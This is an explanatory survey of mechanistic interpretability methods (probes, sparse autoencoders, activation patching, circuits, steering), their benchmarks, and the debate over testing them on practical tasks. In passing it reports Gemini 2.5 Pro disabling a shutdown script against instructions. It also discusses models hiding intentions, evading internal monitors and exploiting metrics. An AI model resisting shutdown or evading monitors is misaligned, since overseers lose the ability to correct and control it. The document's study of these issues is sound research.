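# Testing mechanistic interpretability on the tasks it is meant to support

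## What are circuits and features, and what are they meant to help with?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. It is needed because developers choose a network's architecture, data and training procedure, but training sets its millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Not everyone in the field thinks its findings meet that standard, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes mounting concern that much of the work has had little practical effect.

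### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It first looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) called an embedding for each token. A series of layers then updates these vectors, one layer after another.

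Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At a given position, a head assigns a weight to that position and each earlier one, then brings in a weighted mixture of their contents. In the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", attention lets the computation at "of" draw on the computation at "Needle". The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result. The entries of the longer vector are the neurons. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common view of the MLP as a memory, in which the first half detects a pattern (the "key") and the second half writes out the associated content (the "value").

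Neither component overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream:

stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

(The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) Since the stream is a sum, researchers can split it into contributions from separate components. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into next-token probabilities.

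An activation is a vector that the network computes at one layer and position while processing an input. Activations differ with every prompt, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. Most of the methods below read or change activations.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that they take to stand for one concept each. This is a working approximation, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that some concepts have more complicated shapes than a straight line.

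### Probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution

A linear probe is a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples. The researcher collects activations from, say, a thousand harmful and a thousand harmless requests, and fits a weight for each entry of the activation vector so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. The weighted sum gives a score for any new activation, and the weights give a direction. High accuracy shows that the information is present at that layer, but later layers may not use it. A flexible enough probe can also succeed by memorising noise, so one check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how accurate it still is.

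A probe can only find what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation *h* as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary *D*:

*h* ≈ *D z*, with most entries of *z* equal to zero

Here *z* records how strongly each feature is active. The standard training objective penalizes both the error in reconstructing *h* and the total size of the entries in *z*. The dictionary is larger than the activation, often four to eight times as large in a model's middle layers. Some variants fix the number of active features, at values from 32 to about 150.

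An SAE produces a list of unnamed active features for each token. To name a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model writes a short description of what they share. Problems can arise, for example, when two training runs with different random seeds produce different dictionaries, or when a general feature fails to fire because a narrower one has absorbed its direction.

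Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input, or each internal feature, contributed to a particular output. A common technique uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each input value or feature activation changed slightly. The result is a map of influential pixels for an image classifier, and may be a ranking of tokens or SAE features for a language model. These scores take little compute, but different attribution methods can give very different explanations of the same prediction, and Barez and colleagues note that some methods' scores barely change when the model's parameters do.

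### Activation patching

Activation patching tests a causal claim directly by copying an activation from one run of a model into another and measuring how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one activation with its saved counterpart. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark.

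The choice of prompts determines what such an experiment can find. These two prompts differ only in the landmark, so patching between them will not reveal the parts of the model that detect that the sentence is in English. Pairing the Colosseum sentence with its Italian translation would reveal those parts while keeping the landmark the same.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run shows whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into a clean run shows whether the original was necessary. The two tests can give different results. If an output needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone does not restore the output, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either component is enough, restoring A alone restores the output, but corrupting A alone has no effect because B still produces the output.

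### A worked example: where does "Seattle" come from?

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that uses three kinds of run to find where a model recalls a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

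1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher saves the activations at every layer and token.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the four tokens that make up "The Space Needle" and leaves the other words alone. The probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001, since the model can no longer tell which landmark the sentence is about.
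3. In the restored run, the noise stays in place, but at one token and layer the researcher overwrites the activation with the saved clean one. The rest of the computation then proceeds as usual, and the probability may rise again.

The size of that rise is the tracing effect. For token *t* and layer *ℓ*:

tracing effect = *p*(Seattle | noised subject, clean activation at *t*, *ℓ*) − *p*(Seattle | noised subject)

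Repeating the third step for every token and layer gives a grid of effects, and the largest values show where restoring a clean activation most increases the probability of the answer. To compare facts that start from different probabilities, Hase and colleagues divide the effect by the drop that the noise caused, here 0.923 − 0.001 = 0.922. For instance, if restoring one site raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.4, the tracing effect would be 0.4 − 0.001 = 0.399 and the fraction restored would be about 0.43.

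A "site" is usually wider than in the formula because researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once, ten in the Space Needle illustration and five in the main experiments of Hase and colleagues. A peak at layer 6 therefore refers to a band of layers centred on layer 6.

Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name. They also built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing),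 which rewrites a fact by changing one MLP weight matrix. Hase and colleagues examined whether a trace shows the best place to make such an edit and concluded that it mostly does not.

A trace can be misread even when it is used only to map where recall happens. A clean activation from layer 15 already contains the results of clean computation in earlier layers, so restoring it can bring back the answer even if important work happened in those layers. Meng and colleagues found their results robust across noise settings, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than the original method used, a model can recover the right answer without any restoration. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that the choice of corruption and metric could change the conclusions, and recommended swapping in different tokens instead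 of adding noise.

### Circuits and steering

Patching one site at a time produces a list of places that matter. A circuit also describes how they work together. It is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. The best-known example, the induction circuit, continues repeated patterns. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model should predict C. In a small two-layer transformer, one attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position holding C also records that the previous token was B. At the second B, another head attends to the position with that record and raises the probability of C.

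To find a circuit, a researcher supplies the model, a set of prompts that bring out the behaviour, and a measure of performance. One automatic method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), works back from the output, patching each connection in turn and deleting it if the patch changes the measure by less than a set threshold. The remaining connections form a graph. Newer methods use learned features as the graph's nodes instead of whole heads and MLPs, which makes the graph easier to read. To do this, they replace the model's MLPs with an approximation, so the graph may cover only part of what the original model does.

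Researchers judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation matches the computation the model performs. Removing a faithful circuit should destroy the behaviour, and running it with everything else disabled should reproduce the behaviour. Few circuits pass both tests completely while staying small. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits usually explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. Backup components are part of the difficulty, because when researchers disable an important attention head, another may compensate. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the disabled head looked much less important than it was.

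Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. A simple way to get the vector is to subtract the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. For example, subtracting the average for prompts the model answers from the average for prompts it refuses gives a refusal direction. Adding a multiple of this direction makes refusal more likely, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely. Steering requires no retraining. It also serves as a check on probes and SAEs, because if a direction represents refusal, adding it should change how often the model refuses. Even when this works, it doesn't explain the mechanism, since adding one vector can change several features at once.

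### The promised uses

All these methods are white-box tools, which read or change a model's internals. Black-box tools use only inputs and outputs, and anyone with access to a model can try them. The argument for the extra effort of white-box methods is that people could use the findings. Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable when it leads people to make decisions outside interpretability research that they would not otherwise have made. Researchers have proposed six main uses.

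- Detecting harmful requests or dangerous reasoning while a model runs. An internal monitor succeeds if it catches more of them than a filter that reads only the text, at the same rate of false alarms.
- Editing facts that are wrong or out of date. After a good edit the model gives the new answer to the original prompt and to paraphrases of it, and its answers about similar subjects stay the same.
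- Repairing unwanted behaviour by changing the components behind it. The fault should disappear without costly retraining and without damage to the model's other abilities.
- Debugging models and their training data. Barez and colleagues propose a direct measure of success: how much more often people fix an error when they have the explanation than when they do not.
- Auditing a model for behaviour that its developers do not know about or that it conceals under test. White-box tools earn their place if investigators find hidden behaviour that they would have missed by questioning the model.
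- Deciding on a release. Success here means that the people responsible released, delayed or restricted a model because of an internal finding, and would have chosen differently without it.

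## Why test an explanation on a task at all?

Interpretability researchers usually test a circuit or feature by comparing it with the model it came from, without using it for anything. These tests are quick and make methods easier to compare, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 show that poor explanations can score well on them. This is one reason some researchers want to see an explanation help with a practical task before relying on it.

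### Faithfulness scores

The standard faithfulness score for a circuit is the share of the model's performance that the circuit recovers on its own. To measure it, a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit by replacing those activations with zeros, averages, or activations from a different prompt.

Researchers often measure performance as the difference between two of the model's raw output scores, or logits. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the right answer is "Mary", but it would be "John" if Mary were giving the apple. The logit difference is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", and a large positive value means that the model is much more likely to output "Mary" than "John". This task, indirect object identification (IOI), is one of the most studied in the field.

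Writing *m* for the logit difference:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(everything ablated)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(everything ablated))

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the model with everything ablated has 0, and the circuit has 3.4. The circuit's faithfulness is 3.4 / 4.0, or 85%. Subtracting the ablated model's logit difference matters when that model still gives one name a higher logit. If its logit difference were 1.0, the same circuit would score (3.4 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0), or 80%.

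A circuit's faithfulness score can exceed 100%, because some components push against the right answer and a circuit can leave them out. Whether that is good depends on what the researcher wants from the circuit, so *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the full model's, faults included, so 0 is best. At a given size, a circuit with 120% faithfulness does better on CPR than one with 85%, but worse on CMD, because it is 20 points from the full model rather than 15.

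Both scores cover a range of circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, so the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary cut-off. On a plot of faithfulness against circuit size, CPR is the area under the curve and CMD is the area between the curve and the 100% line.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

These scores are part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues built because new methods were hard to compare when papers tended to use different tasks and metrics. MIB fixes four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. It also fixes the alternative prompts that supply replacement activations, and keeps some test data private. The five models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B, and one the team trained to contain a known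 IOI circuit.

One of the benchmark's two tracks compares methods for finding circuits. Patching every connection separately is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches at once. A more careful variant, EAP-IG, averages gradients over several steps between the two prompts. The table gives some of the results. For the model with a known circuit, the score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one.

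| Method | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 (0 is best) | CMD, IOI in Qwen-2.5 (0 is best) | Known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.71 |

EAP-IG did best on average, and its CMD stayed at or below 0.22 on every task and model. The exact method did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it takes a lot of compute. It also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many are removed together.

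The other track tests whether a set of features plays the role of a variable in a simple algorithm. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. The researcher runs it on 30 + 47, which needs no carry, and copies the supposed "carry" features into the run on 17 + 25. If those features hold the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is how often the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

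By this measure, distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions using the proposed algorithm as a guide, found the best features. For the position of the right answer in the easier science questions, DAS averaged 76% accuracy across layers in Gemma-2, compared with 63% for selecting individual neurons, 54% for selecting SAE features, and 43% for copying the whole activation. No method worked well for the carry. Results were at chance for Gemma-2 and only slightly better for Llama-3.1, so these models may not carry a one at all, or may represent the carry in a form that none of the methods can find.

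SAEs did poorly on MIB, but the benchmark requires the researcher to name the variable in advance, which favours a method trained to find that variable. SAEs are also used to find concepts that nobody has named, and MIB doesn't measure how well they do this.

Later entries improved on some of these numbers. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. Averaging the scores of several methods helped, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. On IOI in GPT-2, the best CMD among the new entries was 0.02, compared with 0.03 for EAP-IG, so there is almost no room left to improve CMD on this task.

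### High scores for the wrong circuit

A circuit that reproduces the model's output may still differ from the one the model uses. The indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 Small is a good place to check, because researchers had already worked out by hand which attention heads perform the task. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compares the circuits that six algorithms find with this known set. The circuits found by three algorithms from the EAP family recovered the behaviour perfectly in a patching test, but they included only 60–67% of the known heads. The researchers could not detect this mismatch from the faithfulness scores and saw it only when they measured the overlap directly.

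Some of the gap comes from how researchers do the ablation. If a circuit includes one connection out of an attention head, a common procedure keeps all of that head's outgoing connections, including those the circuit-finding algorithm rejected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures how much this raises accuracy. With the extra connections, a core circuit got 51–99% of answers right, depending on the model. With only the selected connections, it got 12–62%. The difference was 22 percentage points in Pythia-70m, a small open model, and 85 points in the larger Pythia-1.4b.

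In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of exactly the same size to test whether the more faithful circuit also better reproduced the full model's answers on new prompts. They measured faithfulness by how close a circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's. For circuits that four automatic methods had found in pretrained language models, the more faithful circuit was worse at reproducing the answers in 13–24% of pairs. Two other ways of calculating faithfulness had similar error rates.

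Their explanation is that ablation gives the remaining components inputs that would never occur in normal operation, so a circuit may score well because it happens to handle those inputs. To test this, they took 100 wrongly ranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. In 96 of the pairs, the better circuit then scored higher on faithfulness, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones.

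How much this matters depends on the ablation method. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, choosing the wrong discovered circuit lowered agreement by only one or two percentage points on average. Replacing activations with zeros led to much larger losses. In one experiment, Geng and colleagues made small and large changes to a known circuit for completing a year range, where the second year must be later than the first. With zeros, the worse of two altered circuits had the higher faithfulness score 53% of the time, and the average loss was 26 points. The 96 reversals show that a circuit's surroundings can cause a wrong ranking, but not how often they are the main cause, because the team chose persistent errors and tried up to 50 restorations for each.

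*MechRL* (2026), which trains AI agents to search for circuits, adds three tests to faithfulness because an agent might achieve a high faithfulness score by exploiting the metric. The circuit should contain components that people had already identified, removing it should destroy the behaviour, and a random circuit of the same size should fail. The first test is the most direct, but it requires an existing explanation of the behaviour, and there usually isn't one for a new behaviour in a large model.

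All these scores also depend on the experiment working as described. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI evaluator that reruns the code behind interpretability research. They applied it to 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, though a project failed a check if any one of three automated runs marked it as a failure. Many failures were mundane, such as missing packages or mismatched array sizes, but others affected the results. In one agent's project, the reported score for a circuit was 0.66, but the evaluator got 0.72 when it repeated the work, because the agent had used only a subset of the examples.

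### Illusory findings and unimportant ones

The interpretability researcher Samuel Marks gave a more general argument for practical tests in an August 2024 talk. He worries that a finding may only look like an insight into the model, or that it may be true but make no difference to anything.

Marks's main example of an illusion is the saliency map, the pixel map that feature attribution produces for an image classifier. For a photograph of a bird, a map might highlight the outline, eye and beak, which looks like good evidence that the network recognises birds by sensible features. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues made maps for networks with random weights as a control, and for some popular methods the results were just as convincing. These networks had not been trained to recognise birds, so those maps must have been showing something else, probably the edges in the photograph. Marks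 later added that saliency maps may have been useful in some cases. He had heard of researchers who used them to notice that the labels were written inside some of their images.

The same control has since raised doubts about SAEs. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Their features scored surprisingly similarly to those from trained transformers on how well a written description predicts when a feature fires. The features may still be meaningful, because text contains a lot of structure that a random network can pass along. But describing that structure reveals little about what a model learned in training.

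Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial data from features they had chosen, so they could count how many an SAE recovered. Three of the four types of SAE they tested recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though they captured about 71% of the variation in the data. On activations from real models, the team compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they had fixed part of the dictionary or its activity at random. The random versions did about as well as the ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for classification, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. Classification and editing are closer to practical tasks, so a task alone does not expose an illusion, and researchers also need to check how well something much simpler would have done.

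Random controls cannot rule out findings that are true but unimportant. Marks imagines a researcher who discovers that, because of a rounding quirk, GPT-2's embedding for the words "tough luck" is 1.00001 times as long as it should be. The finding would pass any accuracy check but have no practical use. A field can also produce real insights that accumulate too slowly to be useful. Some neuroscientists have long hoped that their work would lead to a truth serum, but as far as Marks knows, neuroscience has produced nothing that works better than alcohol.

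Marks proposes that researchers demonstrate their findings on a downstream task, meaning one whose goal they can state without mentioning interpretability. "Make this model more honest" qualifies, but "Find the circuit for this behaviour" does not, since only interpretability could achieve it. The method should also beat a baseline, the best simpler method with the same resources. An illusory finding should fail when someone tries to use it, and an unimportant one should leave the result unchanged, so success is evidence that the finding is real and important. The task can be artificial, because Marks is asking only for this evidence, not for a product.

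However, a method such as steering can succeed for reasons unrelated to the explanation that inspired it. Success on a task is therefore more direct evidence that the method is useful than that the explanation is correct. Testing the explanation requires a task that the method would fail if the explanation were false.

### The pragmatic position

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that, for reasons like these, it had largely moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The team wants each project to have a "North Star", a real goal such as detecting deception in future systems, and a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal.

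The team's main evidence is its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. Researchers had been judging SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. New designs reduced the error, but nobody knew how small it had to be for an SAE to be useful, or what a slightly smaller error would make possible. The team says it learned much more by trying SAEs on practical problems. SAEs often did poorly when researchers already knew what they were looking for, and better when researchers wanted to discover something unexpected. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

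Another lesson was to try simple methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a list of maths problems on a computer. After learning that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. To find out whether this was a sign of self-preservation, the team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the maths or accept the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to look inside the model.

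White-box methods still have a place in this approach. The Google DeepMind team's leading example is Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make the model less aware that it was being tested. The team points out that this worked with a single steering vector and a very incomplete understanding of the model.

A proxy task can also test understanding itself, as when researchers predict that removing a refusal direction will make a model answer harmful requests. The team counts such a prediction as a proxy task if the outcome is a change in behaviour rather than another interpretability score. The pragmatic position is therefore broader than its name suggests, and it covers much of what critics say they want to protect. Orgad and colleagues also do not ask every project to have an immediate use.

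### Should researchers still aim for full understanding?

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the older goal. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal view, compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a small and perhaps misleading clue. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing, and often reveals that the programmer's assumptions were wrong. A similar tool for models might help when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they would if a model were hiding its intentions.

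Gao also argues that developers who do not know why a safety method works cannot tell when it will stop working. AGI will probably differ a lot from current models, so Gao expects understanding to carry over better than a collection of fixes that happened to work on earlier systems.

Google DeepMind's team accepts that ambitious work might succeed and does not want it to stop, but says progress has been disappointing. Gao disagrees about the progress. The 2022 IOI circuit has more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and leaves out the MLPs. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Its circuits also passed a harder ablation test, which used averages from all the training text instead of only the task's prompts. The comparison is not quite even, because the team trained new models that were easier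 to interpret, and nobody has yet shown that the approach works on existing ones.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure progress. Gao thinks that ambitious interpretability already has good feedback. One strict test replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if the explanation is right, then checks whether the model still works. Every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests of this kind, so there is plenty of room to improve. Google DeepMind's team would judge ambitious projects by practical results, like any others. Geng and colleagues found that a better score on an ablation test may point to a worse circuit, which gives the team's view some support. Gao expects researchers to find such flaws and replace the tests as they go.

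A critic who commented on Gao's post doubts that the goal makes sense. Models contain more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Even a complete answer to one question would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines it, and networks have backup components that make this very hard. If the goal is only to have better evidence than other methods provide, the critic says, it is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic goal. The critic still likes most of the ambitious projects and thinks they are more likely to apply to very different future systems.

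If developers train a model to reduce an internal signal of bad behaviour, the model may learn to hide the signal, which limits how far they can rely on any monitor. Another commenter gave this as a reason to keep pursuing both approaches, and it may be the best one. Deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause of the behaviour, and might be harder for a model to evade. Much then depends on whether ambitious methods can mature in time. This commenter counts a project as promising if it could produce useful results with ten years of effort and a lot of help from AI, a more patient standard than Google DeepMind's team applies.

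### Curiosity and elegance

David Bau, who leads an interpretability laboratory, replies to the pragmatic position in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) with the history of the telescope. In 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making lenses for spectacles, which were extremely useful. The telescope followed in 1608. Galileo improved it, showed the Venetian senate distant ships hours before anyone could see them by eye, and received a large pay rise. Then he pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity to ask what thinking is, because for the first time there is a second example of it to examine.

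One of Bau's readers objected that Galileo was not idly curious, but had been working on the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the text. This brings the two sides closer, since a researcher with a definite question can usually say what observation would count as an answer. The story also gives Marks some support, because the telescope had passed a practical test before Galileo used it on the sky. Anyone who doubted that it showed real ships could check by waiting a few hours for them to come into view.

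Other critics go further and argue that nobody can plan for the most important discoveries. Newton could not have said in advance how mechanics would change the world, and if progress required practical results, Darwin's theory would not have counted until it helped someone breed better crops. These critics would judge interpretability by whether it makes surprising predictions that turn out to be right. The Google DeepMind team agrees with much of this. It lets researchers explore without a task, suggests that they pause to assess their progress after about two weeks, and allows them to choose the proxy task afterwards. But it thinks that too many researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work, and that satisfying ideas are often wrong or unimportant.

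The two-week limit is probably the weakest part of this advice. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which Google DeepMind's researchers admire, uses practical tasks mainly as a final check. In one project Lindsey supervised, researchers spent a month or two, with no clear goal, asking what a language model's "assistant" character is. They found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to it, and only then asked whether strengthening that direction would make the model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind's team accepts that starting with a task might have led nowhere. It attributes the success partly to good judgement and partly to the researchers having had, unlike most, early access to new models, where almost any exploration may turn up something interesting.

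A related dispute is about elegance. Marks imagined Claude Shannon, who founded information theory at Bell Labs, having to justify the work to the head of AT&T. Shannon could say that the theory is interesting, or that it helps with other questions in information theory, but Marks thinks the best answer is that it solves a problem nobody else can solve. One reader preferred the answer that the theory is interesting. Information theory turned out to be useful in fields far from telephones, and the reader thought its elegance was the best early sign of that.

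A successful application is better evidence than elegance when a theory has had few applications, since mathematics is full of elegant structures with no known use. Once a theory has proved useful many times, one more application adds little, and elegance may then be the better guide to how far it will spread. For interpretability methods with few clear wins over simpler ones, another success would still be quite informative.

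### When a proxy drifts from its goal

The harder researchers work to improve their results on a practical proxy task, the more likely they are to exploit its peculiarities and stop making progress toward the real goal. This is Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of the pragmatic position, identifies this as the position's main risk.

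Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that might learn to spot models that write "I should lie now" in their reasoning. It would do very well on a benchmark full of such cases but miss a model that deceived people strategically without admitting it. The team recommends that researchers keep looking for ways the proxy and the goal could diverge, test on different kinds of data, and change the task when it no longer measures what they care about. Lindsey's approach adds the safeguard of keeping the final measurement out of the search. A researcher who wants to know how a model behaves when it does not suspect a test can tune a steering vector to remove the suspicion, but tuning it until the model misbehaves would make the result meaningless.

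Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) that these precautions miss a deeper problem. In Yogesh's view, researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving a metric, because a project that promises both will end up putting the metric first. The argument is fair for tasks like raising a benchmark score, where any trick that works will do. It is less convincing when the task is to predict how a model will respond to an untried change, since a researcher who misunderstands the model will tend to predict wrongly.

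Avoiding practical tasks would not avoid the drift either, because faithfulness is also a proxy. Automatic methods search directly for circuits that score well on it, which is why *MechRL* needed its extra tests. The choice between practical tasks and faithfulness depends partly on how easily someone can notice that a measure has failed. If an edit to a fact goes wrong, anyone can ask the model a question and see the wrong answer, but a mistaken circuit may go unnoticed while nobody knows the true one. Failures are harder to notice when the task is detecting deception. Google DeepMind's team says it would be reasonable to postpone work on lie detectors until researchers have more realistic examples of models lying, because without them a good score would mean very little.

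## What does a fair test look like?

A fair test starts with a downstream task, one whose goal does not mention interpretability. One way to check a task is to ask whether a team could succeed at it without looking inside the model. Finding a secret goal that researchers have trained into a model qualifies, because a team might find it by asking the model clever questions.

A fair test also needs answers that someone can mark without trusting the tool under test. This is difficult because people most want internal tools for questions that nothing else can settle, such as whether a model silently suspected it was being tested. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead used a task with clear answers, in which AI agents predicted whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range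 of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the function's inputs were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the rate by 15 points or less. The predictions have no practical value, because anyone with the model can run the edit and see what happens, but this also means each one can be marked right or wrong.

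### Equal data and equal access

The next step is to set limits on what each method may use, including labelled examples, queries to the model, access to its weights or activations, computing time, and researchers' tuning time. Tuning time is easy to forget, but if a researcher spends a month on a new method and an afternoon on the baseline, the comparison partly measures the difference in effort.

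Some kinds of access would reveal the answer. Karvonen and colleagues let their agents read activations but not change them, because steering or patching the model could come close to running the edit itself.

A fair test should also limit the questions put to the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) gave every method the same fixed set of inputs. In a personal account of building *Pando*, one of the team contrasts this with AuditBench, an earlier benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, where the black-box baseline ran with a high budget while the SAE tool only supplied results for a fixed set of 50 prompts. Leaving budgets uncontrolled in this way may be closer to how people work, but it makes a tool's contribution hard to separate from the size of the budget. Fixed inputs, however, prevent investigators from choosing each question based on the last answer, as a good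 investigator would. The *Pando* team has considered giving each method a budget to use on any prompts, but then the result would also depend on how well each method picked its prompts.

### Choosing baselines: the honesty example

Suppose a researcher has a new way to make a model more honest. It uses the model's activations and a set of examples of honest and dishonest answers. Marks gives three baselines that it should face:

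- Instruct the model to be more honest. If this works equally well, neither the examples nor the activations were necessary.
- Put some of the examples in the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. This uses the same data without touching the model's internals.
- Fine-tune the model on the examples, meaning continue its training on them. This changes the internals, but nobody has to understand them.

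The table shows how such a contest might turn out when the new method is a steering vector. The figures are invented.

| Method | Honest answers to new questions | Correct answers on a general test |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60% | 70% |
| Instruction | 72% | 70% |
| Few-shot prompting | 77% | 69% |
| Fine-tuning | 82% | 68% |
| Steering vector | 80% | 61% |

Steering gains 20 points on honesty over the unchanged model, which is a large improvement, but fine-tuning gains 22 and lowers the general score much less, so a developer with these results would fine-tune. If the developer could not alter the weights, the best alternative to steering would be few-shot prompting. Steering would beat it by three points on honesty but lose eight on general ability. The limits on resources can therefore decide which method wins, so they should come from a real constraint, because the comparison is pointless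 if fine-tuning is banned only because it would win.

The best baseline may be one that the researcher has not heard of. This happened with Marks's own method, SHIFT, which removes gender-related features from a classifier of professions. Deleting gendered words from the training texts turned out to work about as well.

It isn't always obvious whether a method counts as interpretability or as a baseline. *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* (Marks, 2025) reserves the word "interpretability" for techniques that rely on a person's understanding of the model's internal computation. Marks counts a linear probe as a baseline if people use it only as a yes-or-no classifier, because nobody needs to understand that computation to use it this way.

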